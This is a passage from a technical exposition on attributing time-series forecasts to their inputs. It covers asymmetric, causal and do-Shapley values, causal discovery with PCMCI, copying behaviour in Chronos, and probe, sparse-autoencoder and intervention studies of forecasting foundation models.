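If Sullivan is right, a forecasting model with a high score for lag 12 can help to explain airline traffic, provided that other evidence connects summer travel with school holidays and weather. This is consistent with the conclusion that attributions alone don't settle the cause. In the fan example, the shop could reduce link uncertainty by cutting ice cream prices in randomly chosen weeks and recording fan sales. The score identifies a link worth testing, and the experiment provides the evidence for or against it.

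People can also use what they know about the world to judge a model. Cheng and colleagues imagine two models that predict equally well how much of a protein a cell makes, but whose scores point to different genes. Biologists can inspect the genes and trust the model that better fits what they know. The scores help them assess the models, but their knowledge of the genes comes from earlier research.

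### Asymmetric Shapley values

Instead of drawing causal conclusions from the scores, an analyst can put causal knowledge into them. Ordinary Shapley values give equal weight to every order in which inputs can become known. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, let the user choose the weights. With two inputs there are only two orders, so the scores are

$$\phi_1 = w_{12}\,[v(\{1\}) - v(\varnothing)] + w_{21}\,[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})],$$

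$$\phi_2 = w_{12}\,[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})] + w_{21}\,[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)].$$

The weight $w_{12}$ applies to the order in which input 1 comes first, and the two weights sum to 1. Setting both to one half gives ordinary Shapley values. A user who believes that input 1 influences input 2 sets $w_{12}$ to 1. Input 1 then gets credit for everything it reveals about the forecast, including what it reveals through input 2, and input 2 gets credit only for what it adds to that. Frye and colleagues use conditional replacement throughout.

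The choice of weights can change a ranking considerably. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest score when they put age, sex, native country and race before the other inputs, such as education and marital status.

For time series, the natural choice is to put older values first. Frye and colleagues did this for a network that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain activity, recorded in 178 steps. After the first 25 steps, the asymmetric scores fell by a factor of about a hundred, while the ordinary scores changed by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording. To check this, they trained separate models on the signal up to different steps. The accuracy of these models closely matched the running total of the asymmetric scores.

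The scores therefore correctly measure how much each step adds to the steps before it, but they don't show that the start of the recording has any special connection to seizures. As Frye and colleagues say, each recording is an arbitrary snapshot of continuous brain activity, so no part should be systematically more informative than another. The early steps have high scores because they come first in the chosen order, and reversing the order would probably move the high scores to the end.

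### Causal Shapley values

*Causal Shapley Values* changes the replacement rule instead of the weights:

$$v(S) = \mathrm{E}\big[f(X)\,\big|\,do(X_S = x_S)\big].$$

The symbol $do$ means that someone intervenes in the world to set the known inputs to their values. The missing inputs then take values that could result from this intervention. Setting input 1 changes the distribution of input 2 if input 1 causes input 2, but not if the two are related only because a hidden driver affects both.

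For a model that reads only input 2, $f = \beta x_2$, suppose that both inputs average zero and that $\alpha x_1$ is the expected value of input 2 when input 1 is $x_1$. If input 1 influences input 2, the causal Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = \beta x_2 - \tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1.$$

If input 2 influences input 1, or a hidden driver sets both, they are

$$\phi_1 = 0, \qquad \phi_2 = \beta x_2.$$

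These formulas give $\alpha = \beta = 0.8$ for the forecaster that multiplies lag 1 by 0.8, when lag 2 is input 1, lag 1 is input 2 and both lags equal 1.

| Type of score | What the user assumes about the lags | Lag 2 | Lag 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Nothing | 0 | 0.80 |
| Conditional | Nothing | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Asymmetric | Lag 2 comes first | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Causal | Lag 2 influences lag 1 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
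| Causal | A hidden driver sets both | 0 | 0.80 |

The model, the data and the window are the same in every row. The order of events rules out an influence of lag 1 on lag 2, but it doesn't distinguish between the last two rows. A reservoir's level two days ago influences its level yesterday, whereas a shop's sales may be similar on neighbouring days only because the weather is similar, in which case raising sales on one day would not raise them on the next. The user has to know which situation applies before calculating the scores.

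Jullum and colleagues' software requires users to supply at least a partial causal order of the inputs. For causal Shapley values, users must also state which groups of inputs share a hidden driver. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal information would cancel the benefits of their method, and advise users to have an expert check it. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) calculate asymmetric Shapley values efficiently for some models and graphs for which ordinary SHAP is intractable, but the user must still provide the graph.

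A seasonal example shows what users can gain if the causal order is right. *Causal Shapley Values* explains a model that forecasts daily bike rentals in Washington from the date and the weather. The temperature was about 13 degrees on both 10 October and 3 December 2012, and the model forecast 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal scores were nearly the same for both forecasts and gave most of the credit to temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, and causal Shapley values reflected this by dividing the credit between season and temperature. Asymmetric values put most of the emphasis on season. The researchers, not the model, supplied the assumptions that season affects temperature and that the trend comes before both.

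Asymmetric values are also highly sensitive to small changes in the assumed structure. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no inputs is "yes". When the output is 1, each input has a score of 1/4. If the user declares that input 1 comes before input 2, the scores become 0 and 1/2, even though neither input influences the other.

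Causal Shapley values divide up the model's output and don't measure the causes of the outcome, though their name can suggest that they do. Their causal assumptions are about how the inputs influence each other. For the fan forecaster, setting $X$ to 2 makes the output 1.6, so the causal Shapley value of ice cream sales is +1.6, the same as before.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives an even clearer example, in which $X$ influences $M$, $M$ influences $Y$, and a model estimates $M$ from $X$ and $Y$. The causal score is 0.375 for $X$ and works out to 0.125 for $Y$. Changing $Y$ would not change $M$, because $Y$ is an effect of $M$, but $Y$ still has a score because the model uses it as evidence.

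A method called do-SHAP addresses the outcome by applying Shapley's formula to the average outcome that would follow if someone set the inputs in the real world. In the fan example, that average is zero whatever the ice cream sales are, so ice cream sales correctly get a score of zero. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) finds that marginal and conditional SHAP both misrepresent the data-generating process, although conditional scores came closer in its example because half of the coalitions happened to have the same value as under do-SHAP. The method needs a known causal graph, which in the paper's example includes a hidden driver of two of the inputs. Even a correct graph isn't always enough. If all we know about the shop is that temperature and ice cream sales may both affect fan sales, every row of the earlier table remains possible.

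### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery methods try to infer the graph from the data so that users don't have to supply it. In a presentation, Bucur (2025), who helped introduce causal Shapley values, lists an extension in which Wang, Zhang and Fu obtain the graph with an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM. The algorithm assumes linear relationships and uses the shape of non-normal noise to infer which variable influences which. With suitable noise, it can distinguish causal structures that would fit the data equally well if everything were normally distributed, but its standard form also assumes that there are no hidden drivers.

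PCMCI, a well-known method for time series, uses only the data, not a forecasting model. For each series, it starts with all the earlier values that might matter and removes those that add no information once others are known. It then retests each remaining link, taking into account what influenced the supposed cause, so that autocorrelation doesn't create false links. In the reservoir example, it would keep the link from lag 1 and remove the one from lag 2, because lag 2 adds nothing once lag 1 is known.

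*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods* describes a graph of the same form as PCMCI's, but its arrows represent dependences that a trained model has learned rather than dependences in the data. The two graphs can differ when the model has missed a real dependence or learned an accidental one.

To read PCMCI's arrows as causes, we have to assume that there are no hidden common drivers, that relationships stay the same over time, and that no influence takes effect within a single time step. We also have to assume that variables that are independent in the data have no link between them, rather than effects that cancel out. For the shop, PCMCI would draw an arrow from ice cream sales to fan sales unless the data included the temperature, just as the Granger test would.

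These methods can do well in simulations where the true graph is known. *Time series causal discovery with variable lags* (2026) measures accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect graph and lower when links are missed or false. In one comparison, PCMCI scored 0.93 for finding which series were linked and 0.90 when the lags also had to be right. LPCMCI, a version that allows for hidden drivers, scored only 0.42 and 0.49. It missed very few of the links that act at several lags, so its low scores probably reflect many false links.

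The paper's own method, which favours short lags, scored 0.46 and 0.38 in that comparison. When each link had one lag, the method usually identified it correctly, but its average error grew from less than 0.1 steps in the easier simulations to 0.6 in one with both short and long lags. Favouring short lags would be a particular drawback in monthly data, where the most important link may be twelve steps long.

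### Scores compared with known effects

*Causal SHAP* (2025) combines discovery and attribution by inferring a causal graph with the older PC algorithm (the "PC" in PCMCI) and using it to adjust the attribution scores. The paper tests this on two simulated datasets, one about lung cancer and one about heart disease. In the lung cancer data, drinking coffee has no effect on risk, and Causal SHAP correctly scored it zero. It also had the lowest overall error of the six methods compared.

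The results for diet in the heart disease data show how far apart the methods can be:

| Method | Score for diet |
|---|---|
| True effect | 0.55 |
| Causal SHAP | 0.24 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | 0.03 |
| Kernel SHAP | −0.19 |
| SHAP assuming independent inputs | −0.55 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.31 |
| Shapley Flow | 2.40 |

Shapley Flow assigns credit to the arrows of a causal graph instead of to the inputs. The version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent gave a score of almost exactly the right size but with the wrong sign. Causal SHAP got the sign right, but its score was less than half the true effect. The comparison is a little unfair to the ordinary versions of SHAP, which describe a model and aren't meant to estimate effects, but it does test the common habit of reading their scores as effects. The simulations also favoured Causal SHAP, because the researchers chose settings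 to produce clear causal relationships that the PC algorithm could find.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) uses a much larger test, with random causal graphs of 100 to 1,000 inputs and five runs for each size. It compares the ranking of inputs by score with their ranking by true effect. The causal Shapley values in the test come directly from the simulated causal model, so they don't depend on guessing the graph. But with 464 or more inputs, they took so long to calculate that the researchers used only four random orders of the inputs and ten background samples. For graphs of that size, a poor ranking could result from too little sampling even though the causal assumptions were right.

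## Finding out how a forecaster uses its inputs

A forecaster is easier to experiment on than a shop or an economy. Researchers can feed it any series, read and overwrite its internal values, or train it again with one setting changed. Unlike lag scores, even exact ones, these experiments can show what rule a model applies to its inputs and why training led to that rule.

### A rule that copies from a different lag each time

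Chronos is a time-series foundation model from Amazon. It sorts the values of a series into bins and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context Parroting*, describe a strategy that it often uses on chaotic series, which is to find an earlier stretch of the window that resembles the latest one and copy what came next. They turned this strategy into a separate program that needs no training:

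1. Take the last $D$ values of the window.
2. Measure the distance between them and every earlier stretch of $D$ values, leaving out the most recent ones. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences.
3. Pick the closest stretch.
4. Copy the values that followed it. If the copy reaches the end of the window before the forecast is long enough, repeat it.

Suppose the series is 2, 5, 9, 4, 1, 3, 7, 6, 2, 5 and $D$ is 2. The latest pair is (2, 5), which also appears at the start of the series, followed by 9, 4 and 1. The program therefore forecasts 9, 4 and 1, and the 9 comes from lag 8. If the last value is 3 instead of 5, the closest earlier pair to (2, 3) is (1, 3), at a distance of 1, while (2, 5) is at a distance of 2. The program then forecasts 7, 6 and 2, and the 7 comes from lag 4.

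In the first window, a small change in lag 8 changes the next forecast by the same amount, and a small change in any other lag has no effect. LIME with a narrow width therefore gives lag 8 a slope of 1 and every other lag a slope of zero, as it would for a model that always repeats the value from eight steps ago. In the second window, it gives lag 4 the slope of 1 instead. Both explanations are correct, but neither includes the search that chose the lag. Averaging over many windows only divides the attribution among the lags that the program copied.

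Removing one lag at a time doesn't reveal the search either. Changing lag 1 from 5 to 3 made the program copy a different value, but replacing it with the window's average of 4.4 leaves the forecast at 9, because (2, 5) is still the closest pair to (2, 4.4). SHAP also removes lags in combination, so it might give lag 1 some credit, but a reader couldn't tell from the score that lag 1 helps select the value to copy.

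In a monthly series with a stable yearly pattern, the closest match to the latest stretch is often one year back. Lag 12 then gets a high score, even though the program has no rule about years and would treat a cycle of seventeen steps the same way. To test for copying, someone can insert the latest stretch earlier in the window, follow it with an unusual value, and see whether that value appears in the forecast.

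### Forecasting chaos without the equations

Zhang and Gilpin tested the program on 135 simulated chaotic systems from fields such as neuroscience, climate science and astrophysics. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow so fast that long forecasts inevitably fail. Each forecaster received 512 values and predicted the next 300, from 20 random starting points per system. The copying program had a lower error than all six foundation models in the comparison, including Chronos and TimesFM-2.0. Its forecasts also best matched the overall distribution of each system's values. It used about a millionth as much computation as Chronos.

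These results show how accurate forecasts made by copying can be, but they don't show how often Chronos copies. Chronos did better than the program when the windows were short, so it must also forecast in other ways. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that it continues the local trend. Their comparison doesn't include the newer Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5.

Once we know the rule, we can predict how the program will behave in new conditions. A longer window contains closer matches, and Zhang and Gilpin argue that the error of the next-step forecast should shrink in proportion to

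$$L^{-1/d},$$

where $L$ is the length of the window and $d$ is the fractal dimension of the system, a measure of how much space its path fills. If $d$ is 2, a window four times as long halves the error. Across the simulated systems, the measured exponents had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with this prediction.

The program needs no physics to do this. It applied the same four steps to heartbeat recordings and electronic circuits, and across four additional datasets of this kind it was the only method that ranked in the top three on every measure. According to Zhang and Gilpin, a foundation model that can't beat it has arguably failed to learn the underlying physics. As with the earthquake equation, someone can know the rule completely and still not know what process produced the series.

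### Why Chronos might have learned to copy

Some language models contain parts that do something similar. Most language models are transformers, a type of network with units called attention heads that select which earlier positions to take information from. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) defines an induction head as one that finds the previous occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it, so after "A B ... A" it predicts B. This takes two layers. The first stores with each word a record of the word before it, and the second uses those records to find the B that followed the earlier A.

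Zhang and Gilpin suggest that several induction heads working together could produce the copying in Chronos, which might also explain why models trained on text can forecast numbers. This parallel is still only a proposal. In language models, researchers test such ideas by switching heads off. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) feeds a model a sequence of 1,000 common words or word parts twice in a row. It scores each head by how strongly the head attends from each item in the second copy to the item that followed it in the first. It then disables the highest-scoring heads and, for comparison, random ones.

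According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, such experiments confirm the role of induction heads in a small model made only of attention layers, but the mechanism is more complex in larger models. An equivalent test of Chronos would give the model a repeated stretch of numbers and check whether disabling the heads stops the copying.

Comparing differently trained models gives more direct evidence about why a tendency arises. Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, compared Chronos with its successor Chronos-Bolt, which has the same type of network, a similar size and similar training data. But Chronos-Bolt takes in values as continuous numbers instead of bins, and its training penalizes the distance between forecast and outcome instead of rewarding the right bin.

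Chronos starts training with a random internal code for each bin, so the network represents even neighbouring values quite differently. Yu and colleagues found that Chronos's attention concentrates on the most relevant part of the window, while Chronos-Bolt's is spread more widely. They conclude that this makes Chronos better at copying.

Copying can help or harm a forecast. On a plain sine wave, Chronos forecast almost perfectly and Chronos-Bolt made small errors. Yu and colleagues then used a wave whose swings grow and later fade. Suppose the swings so far have heights of 1, 2, 3, 4, 3 and 2. The latest swing best matches the earlier one of height 2, which was followed by a swing of height 3. A copying model therefore forecasts 3, but the right answer is 1. Chronos made this kind of mistake, forecasting growing swings, while Chronos-Bolt did better.

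The training objective also affects how a model handles uncertainty. Yu and colleagues used a series that moved randomly between 0 and 1 with equal odds. Under squared error, the best forecast is 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.25, compared with 0.5 for a forecast of 0 or 1. TimesFM trains on squared error, and its forecasts moved towards the middle. Chronos, which learns a probability for each bin, forecast either 0 or 1.

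Zhang and Gilpin attribute copying more to the training objective, while Yu and colleagues attribute it more to the bins. Comparing Chronos with Chronos-Bolt can't settle this because the models differ in both respects. Someone would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in the objective or only in the bins.

### Information that a model holds but doesn't use

Researchers can also examine a network's internal values while it runs. In *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026) fed sine waves to a very small version of Chronos-Bolt. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from these values whether a wave had a lower or higher frequency. The probes were almost always right in all four blocks of the decoder, the part of the network that produces the forecast.

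The forecasts were much worse. They reproduced the frequency reliably only up to about 25 cycles per 512 values and broke down completely above 130. A yearly cycle in monthly data repeats about 43 times in 512 values, a frequency at which the forecasts were already becoming unstable. Someone who had seen only the probe results would have expected good forecasts. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a model doesn't necessarily use every feature it encodes.

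To test whether the model used the frequency information, Pagani and colleagues erased the part of its internal values that separates low from high frequencies. The typical error in the forecast frequency rose from 137.7 to at most 140.8. The erasure could not have raised the error much, because by their calculation a model with no frequency information would have an error of only about 145.

### Sparse autoencoders and ablation

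A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches the internal values for recurring patterns without such a list. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, applied the method to a version of Chronos with 710 million parameters and 4,096 bins. At each layer, this model describes each position in the series with 1,024 numbers. The autoencoder rewrites them as a combination of features chosen from a set of 8,192, with at most 64 active at a time:

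$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ holds the internal values, $z$ holds the strengths of the features, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. $\mathrm{TopK}$ keeps the 64 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The autoencoder learns the weights $W$ and constants $b$. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a sudden rise in level.

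Ablation tests whether the model uses a feature. Mishra set one feature's strength in $z$ to zero, put the reconstructed values back into the network and measured how much worse the forecasts became. He did this 392 times at three depths of the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input window, and the error rose every time. The largest rise, 38.6, came from ablating a feature in the middle layer, where half of the ablations raised the error by less than 1.3.

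Mishra labeled the features by comparing their activity with simulated series that contained known trends, seasonal patterns and level shifts. In the middle layer, 1,024 features responded to upward shifts and only 45 to seasonality. In the last encoder layer, 1,439 responded to seasonality, but removing 64 features from that layer reduced the error from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra concludes that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes rather than on recognizing periodic patterns.

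If that is right, a high score for a seasonal lag would give the wrong impression of how Chronos works. But the evidence is thin. Mishra could not label 82.8% of the features, and he ran the ablations only on ETT, a family of datasets from electrical transformers. He also based his conclusion on the overall mix of labels in the middle layer, so the features whose ablation did the most damage may not be the ones that detect changes.

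The 392 rises in error are also weaker evidence than they seem, because Mishra apparently compared each altered run with the untouched model. An autoencoder's reconstruction is never perfect, so using it can raise the error even when no feature is removed. In a larger run at the last encoder layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03. Reconstruction error common to every run explains this better than 200 equally important features. It doesn't explain the middle layer, where removing the most important feature raised the error thirty times as much as removing the median one.

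Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, got very different results with PatchTST, a much smaller transformer that reads a series in patches of 16 values and needs separate training for each dataset. Amplifying the ten most active features fivefold moved the forecasts by only 0.031 standard deviations of the series on average, and 0.061 at most. The model's average forecast error was much larger, about 0.2 to 0.5 on most of the datasets.

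Yıldırım's one-layer model forecast nearly as well as a published three-layer version on several benchmarks. He suggests that standard forecasting benchmarks are too simple to require rich internal features, which would help explain why plain linear models do so well on them.

The results for Chronos and PatchTST don't strictly contradict each other. Mishra worked with Chronos, a large pretrained model, and removed features from the main stream, which carries everything on to the next layer. Yıldırım amplified features in a side branch of PatchTST, a small model, where other information can bypass the change. Mishra measured the rise in error, while Yıldırım measured how far the forecasts moved. A fair comparison would require making the same change at the same place in both models.

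Yıldırım cites work by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders found seemingly meaningful features in networks with random, untrained weights, so recognizable features don't necessarily come from training.

Researchers are extending the method to medicine, as in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026). But even a well-labelled feature would not show whether weather or billing caused the gas supplier's January peak.

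### Changing the pattern instead of one value

In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) treat the network as a black box and control the process that generates its input. They argue that changing one input at a time makes intuitive sense for most tabular data but not for time series, where the patterns worth changing are ones such as trend, seasonality and autocorrelation. Their approach also avoids off-distribution inputs, because the process itself generates every input window.

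In some time series, each value is a fixed weight times the previous value, plus noise. If such a series starts from zero and the noise is 1, 0, 0, −1, a weight of 0.3 gives 1, 0.3, 0.09, −0.97, and a weight of 0.6 gives 1, 0.6, 0.36, −0.78. The larger weight makes the series more persistent, and that change alone alters every value after the first.

Jander and colleagues generated series of 200 values, had Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 forecast the next 200, and measured the same property in the input and the forecast. They used six generators with six settings each and repeated every setting with 50 draws of noise. Within each draw, they changed one parameter and kept everything else the same, so any difference between the forecasts came from that parameter.

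| Generator | What they changed | What the forecasts did |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | Average change per step | Chronos-2 preserved it; TimesFM-2.5 made it too small |
| Weighted previous value plus noise | The weight | Both models gave nearly flat forecasts with too much measured persistence |
| Sine wave | Length of the cycle, from 5 to 100 steps | Both models preserved it |
| Regime switch: a line that alternately rises and falls | Steps between turns | Chronos-2 failed from 50 steps and TimesFM-2.5 from 25 |
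| Build-up followed by a sudden reset | Level that triggers the reset | Chronos-2 mostly preserved the pattern; TimesFM-2.5 lost it at high levels |
| Random walk whose moves tend to continue or reverse | Strength of that tendency | Both models made the series too smooth and too persistent |

Jander and colleagues conclude that both models tend to overestimate persistence. Part of this apparent overestimate may come from how persistence is measured. When a series has little persistence, the best forecast is nearly flat after a few steps because the noise is unpredictable. A faint, smooth wobble in that forecast will make it look highly persistent, even though the model captured the low persistence correctly.

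Changing a single value would be a useful check here. A new shock could have produced almost any latest value, so raising lag 1 by one unit keeps the window plausible. If the true weight on lag 1 is 0.3, the next forecast should rise by 0.3.

The regime-switch failures are also hard to interpret. With 50 steps between turns, the input contains only three turns, and with 100 steps it contains one, which is too few to show that the turns are regular. Jander and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the length of the regimes or the number of visible turns caused the failures. Too few turns is a less plausible explanation for TimesFM-2.5, which already failed at 25 steps, when the input contained seven turns.

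The published formula for the build-up series also has a problem. It makes the series rise by about 0.24 per step, so the series would reach only about 48 in 200 steps. An input with a trigger level of 50, 75 or 100 would then contain no reset, and no model could be expected to forecast one. But the paper reports measured trigger levels close to those values, so the published step size is probably wrong.

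Jander and colleagues explain this behavior by pointing to the models' pretraining data. Eleven of the 23 datasets for Chronos-2 concern energy or transport, which probably have daily and weekly cycles, and the artificial data combine trends and seasons. This fits the good results on sine waves better than it fits the failures. According to the same review, the artificial training data for TimesFM included lines with changing slopes, much like the regime-switch series that TimesFM-2.5 failed on, though that description comes from the paper on the original TimesFM and may not apply to version 2.5.

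Jander and colleagues accept that the networks' design could be responsible instead, and that only further experiments can show whether more varied data would help. One such experiment would be to retrain a model with and without regime switches in its training data. An analyst working with a real series also has to decide which generator resembles it. If she forecasts the gas supplier's income, she can learn from the tests that Chronos-2 preserves regular cycles, but not whether the supplier's cycle will continue next year.

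### From SHAP scores to a formula

Attribution can still be a good first step towards finding a rule. In *Explainable Deep Learning for Price—Trade Dynamics*, Naviglio and Lillo (2026) used it to replace a neural network with a short formula. They studied ten Nasdaq stocks in June 2024. For each trade, the network predicted the price change and the signed volume, which is positive when a buyer started the trade and negative when a seller did. Its 40 inputs were the last 20 values of each series. It predicted price changes better than a linear model for nine of the ten stocks.

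The largest SHAP scores were at lag 1. Naviglio and Lillo plotted these scores against the inputs and found two patterns. A purchase pushed the forecast price up and a sale pushed it down, but the effect levelled off for large trades. The score of the last price change depended on the direction of the last trade. If that trade hadn't moved the price, the score reinforced its direction, and if it had, the score tended to work against it. From these shapes they guessed a formula for the next price change:

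$$\hat r_t = \alpha + A\tanh(\beta v_{t-1}) + \operatorname{sign}(v_{t-1})\,\big[C - B\tanh(\lambda\,|r_{t-1}|)\big].$$

Here $v_{t-1}$ is the last signed volume, $r_{t-1}$ is the last price change, and the other letters are constants fitted to the first half of the data. The first $\tanh$ makes the effect of volume level off. The bracket describes the effect of the last price change. If $C$ is 0.2 and $B$ is 0.5, a purchase that left the price unchanged adds 0.2 to the forecast, while one that came with a large price change subtracts 0.3.

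On the second half of the data, the formula predicted price changes better than the linear model for all ten stocks and better than the network for seven, although it used only one lag of each series. For Bank of America, it explained 9.3% of the variance, compared with 5.9% for the network and 4.9% for the linear model.

This is a success for attribution, and it weakens any strict separation between reliance and use. However, Naviglio and Lillo drew on more than the scores to find the formula. They sorted scores from many trades by the sign of the other input and checked that averages of the raw data had similar shapes. They also knew from earlier research that a trade's effect on the price tends to level off as the trade gets larger. Different rules can share the same scores, as the product and the sum did, so the test on new data is much better evidence for the formula than its resemblance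 to the plots.

The formula isn't an exact description of the network either, because it forecasts seven stocks better than the network does. It shows that a simple rule predicts these prices well. To find out how closely the network follows that rule, Naviglio and Lillo would have to compare the formula's forecasts with the network's, especially on unusual inputs.

A trader planning a large purchase needs to know how her own orders will affect the price, and Naviglio and Lillo are clear that SHAP contributions are not causal effects. They also cite evidence that models that forecast well can mislead her. Both linear and nonlinear models fitted to public market data can predict that the price will move almost in proportion to the amount bought and then hardly fall back. When investors carry out large orders, the price typically moves less and less as the order proceeds and partly reverts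 afterwards.
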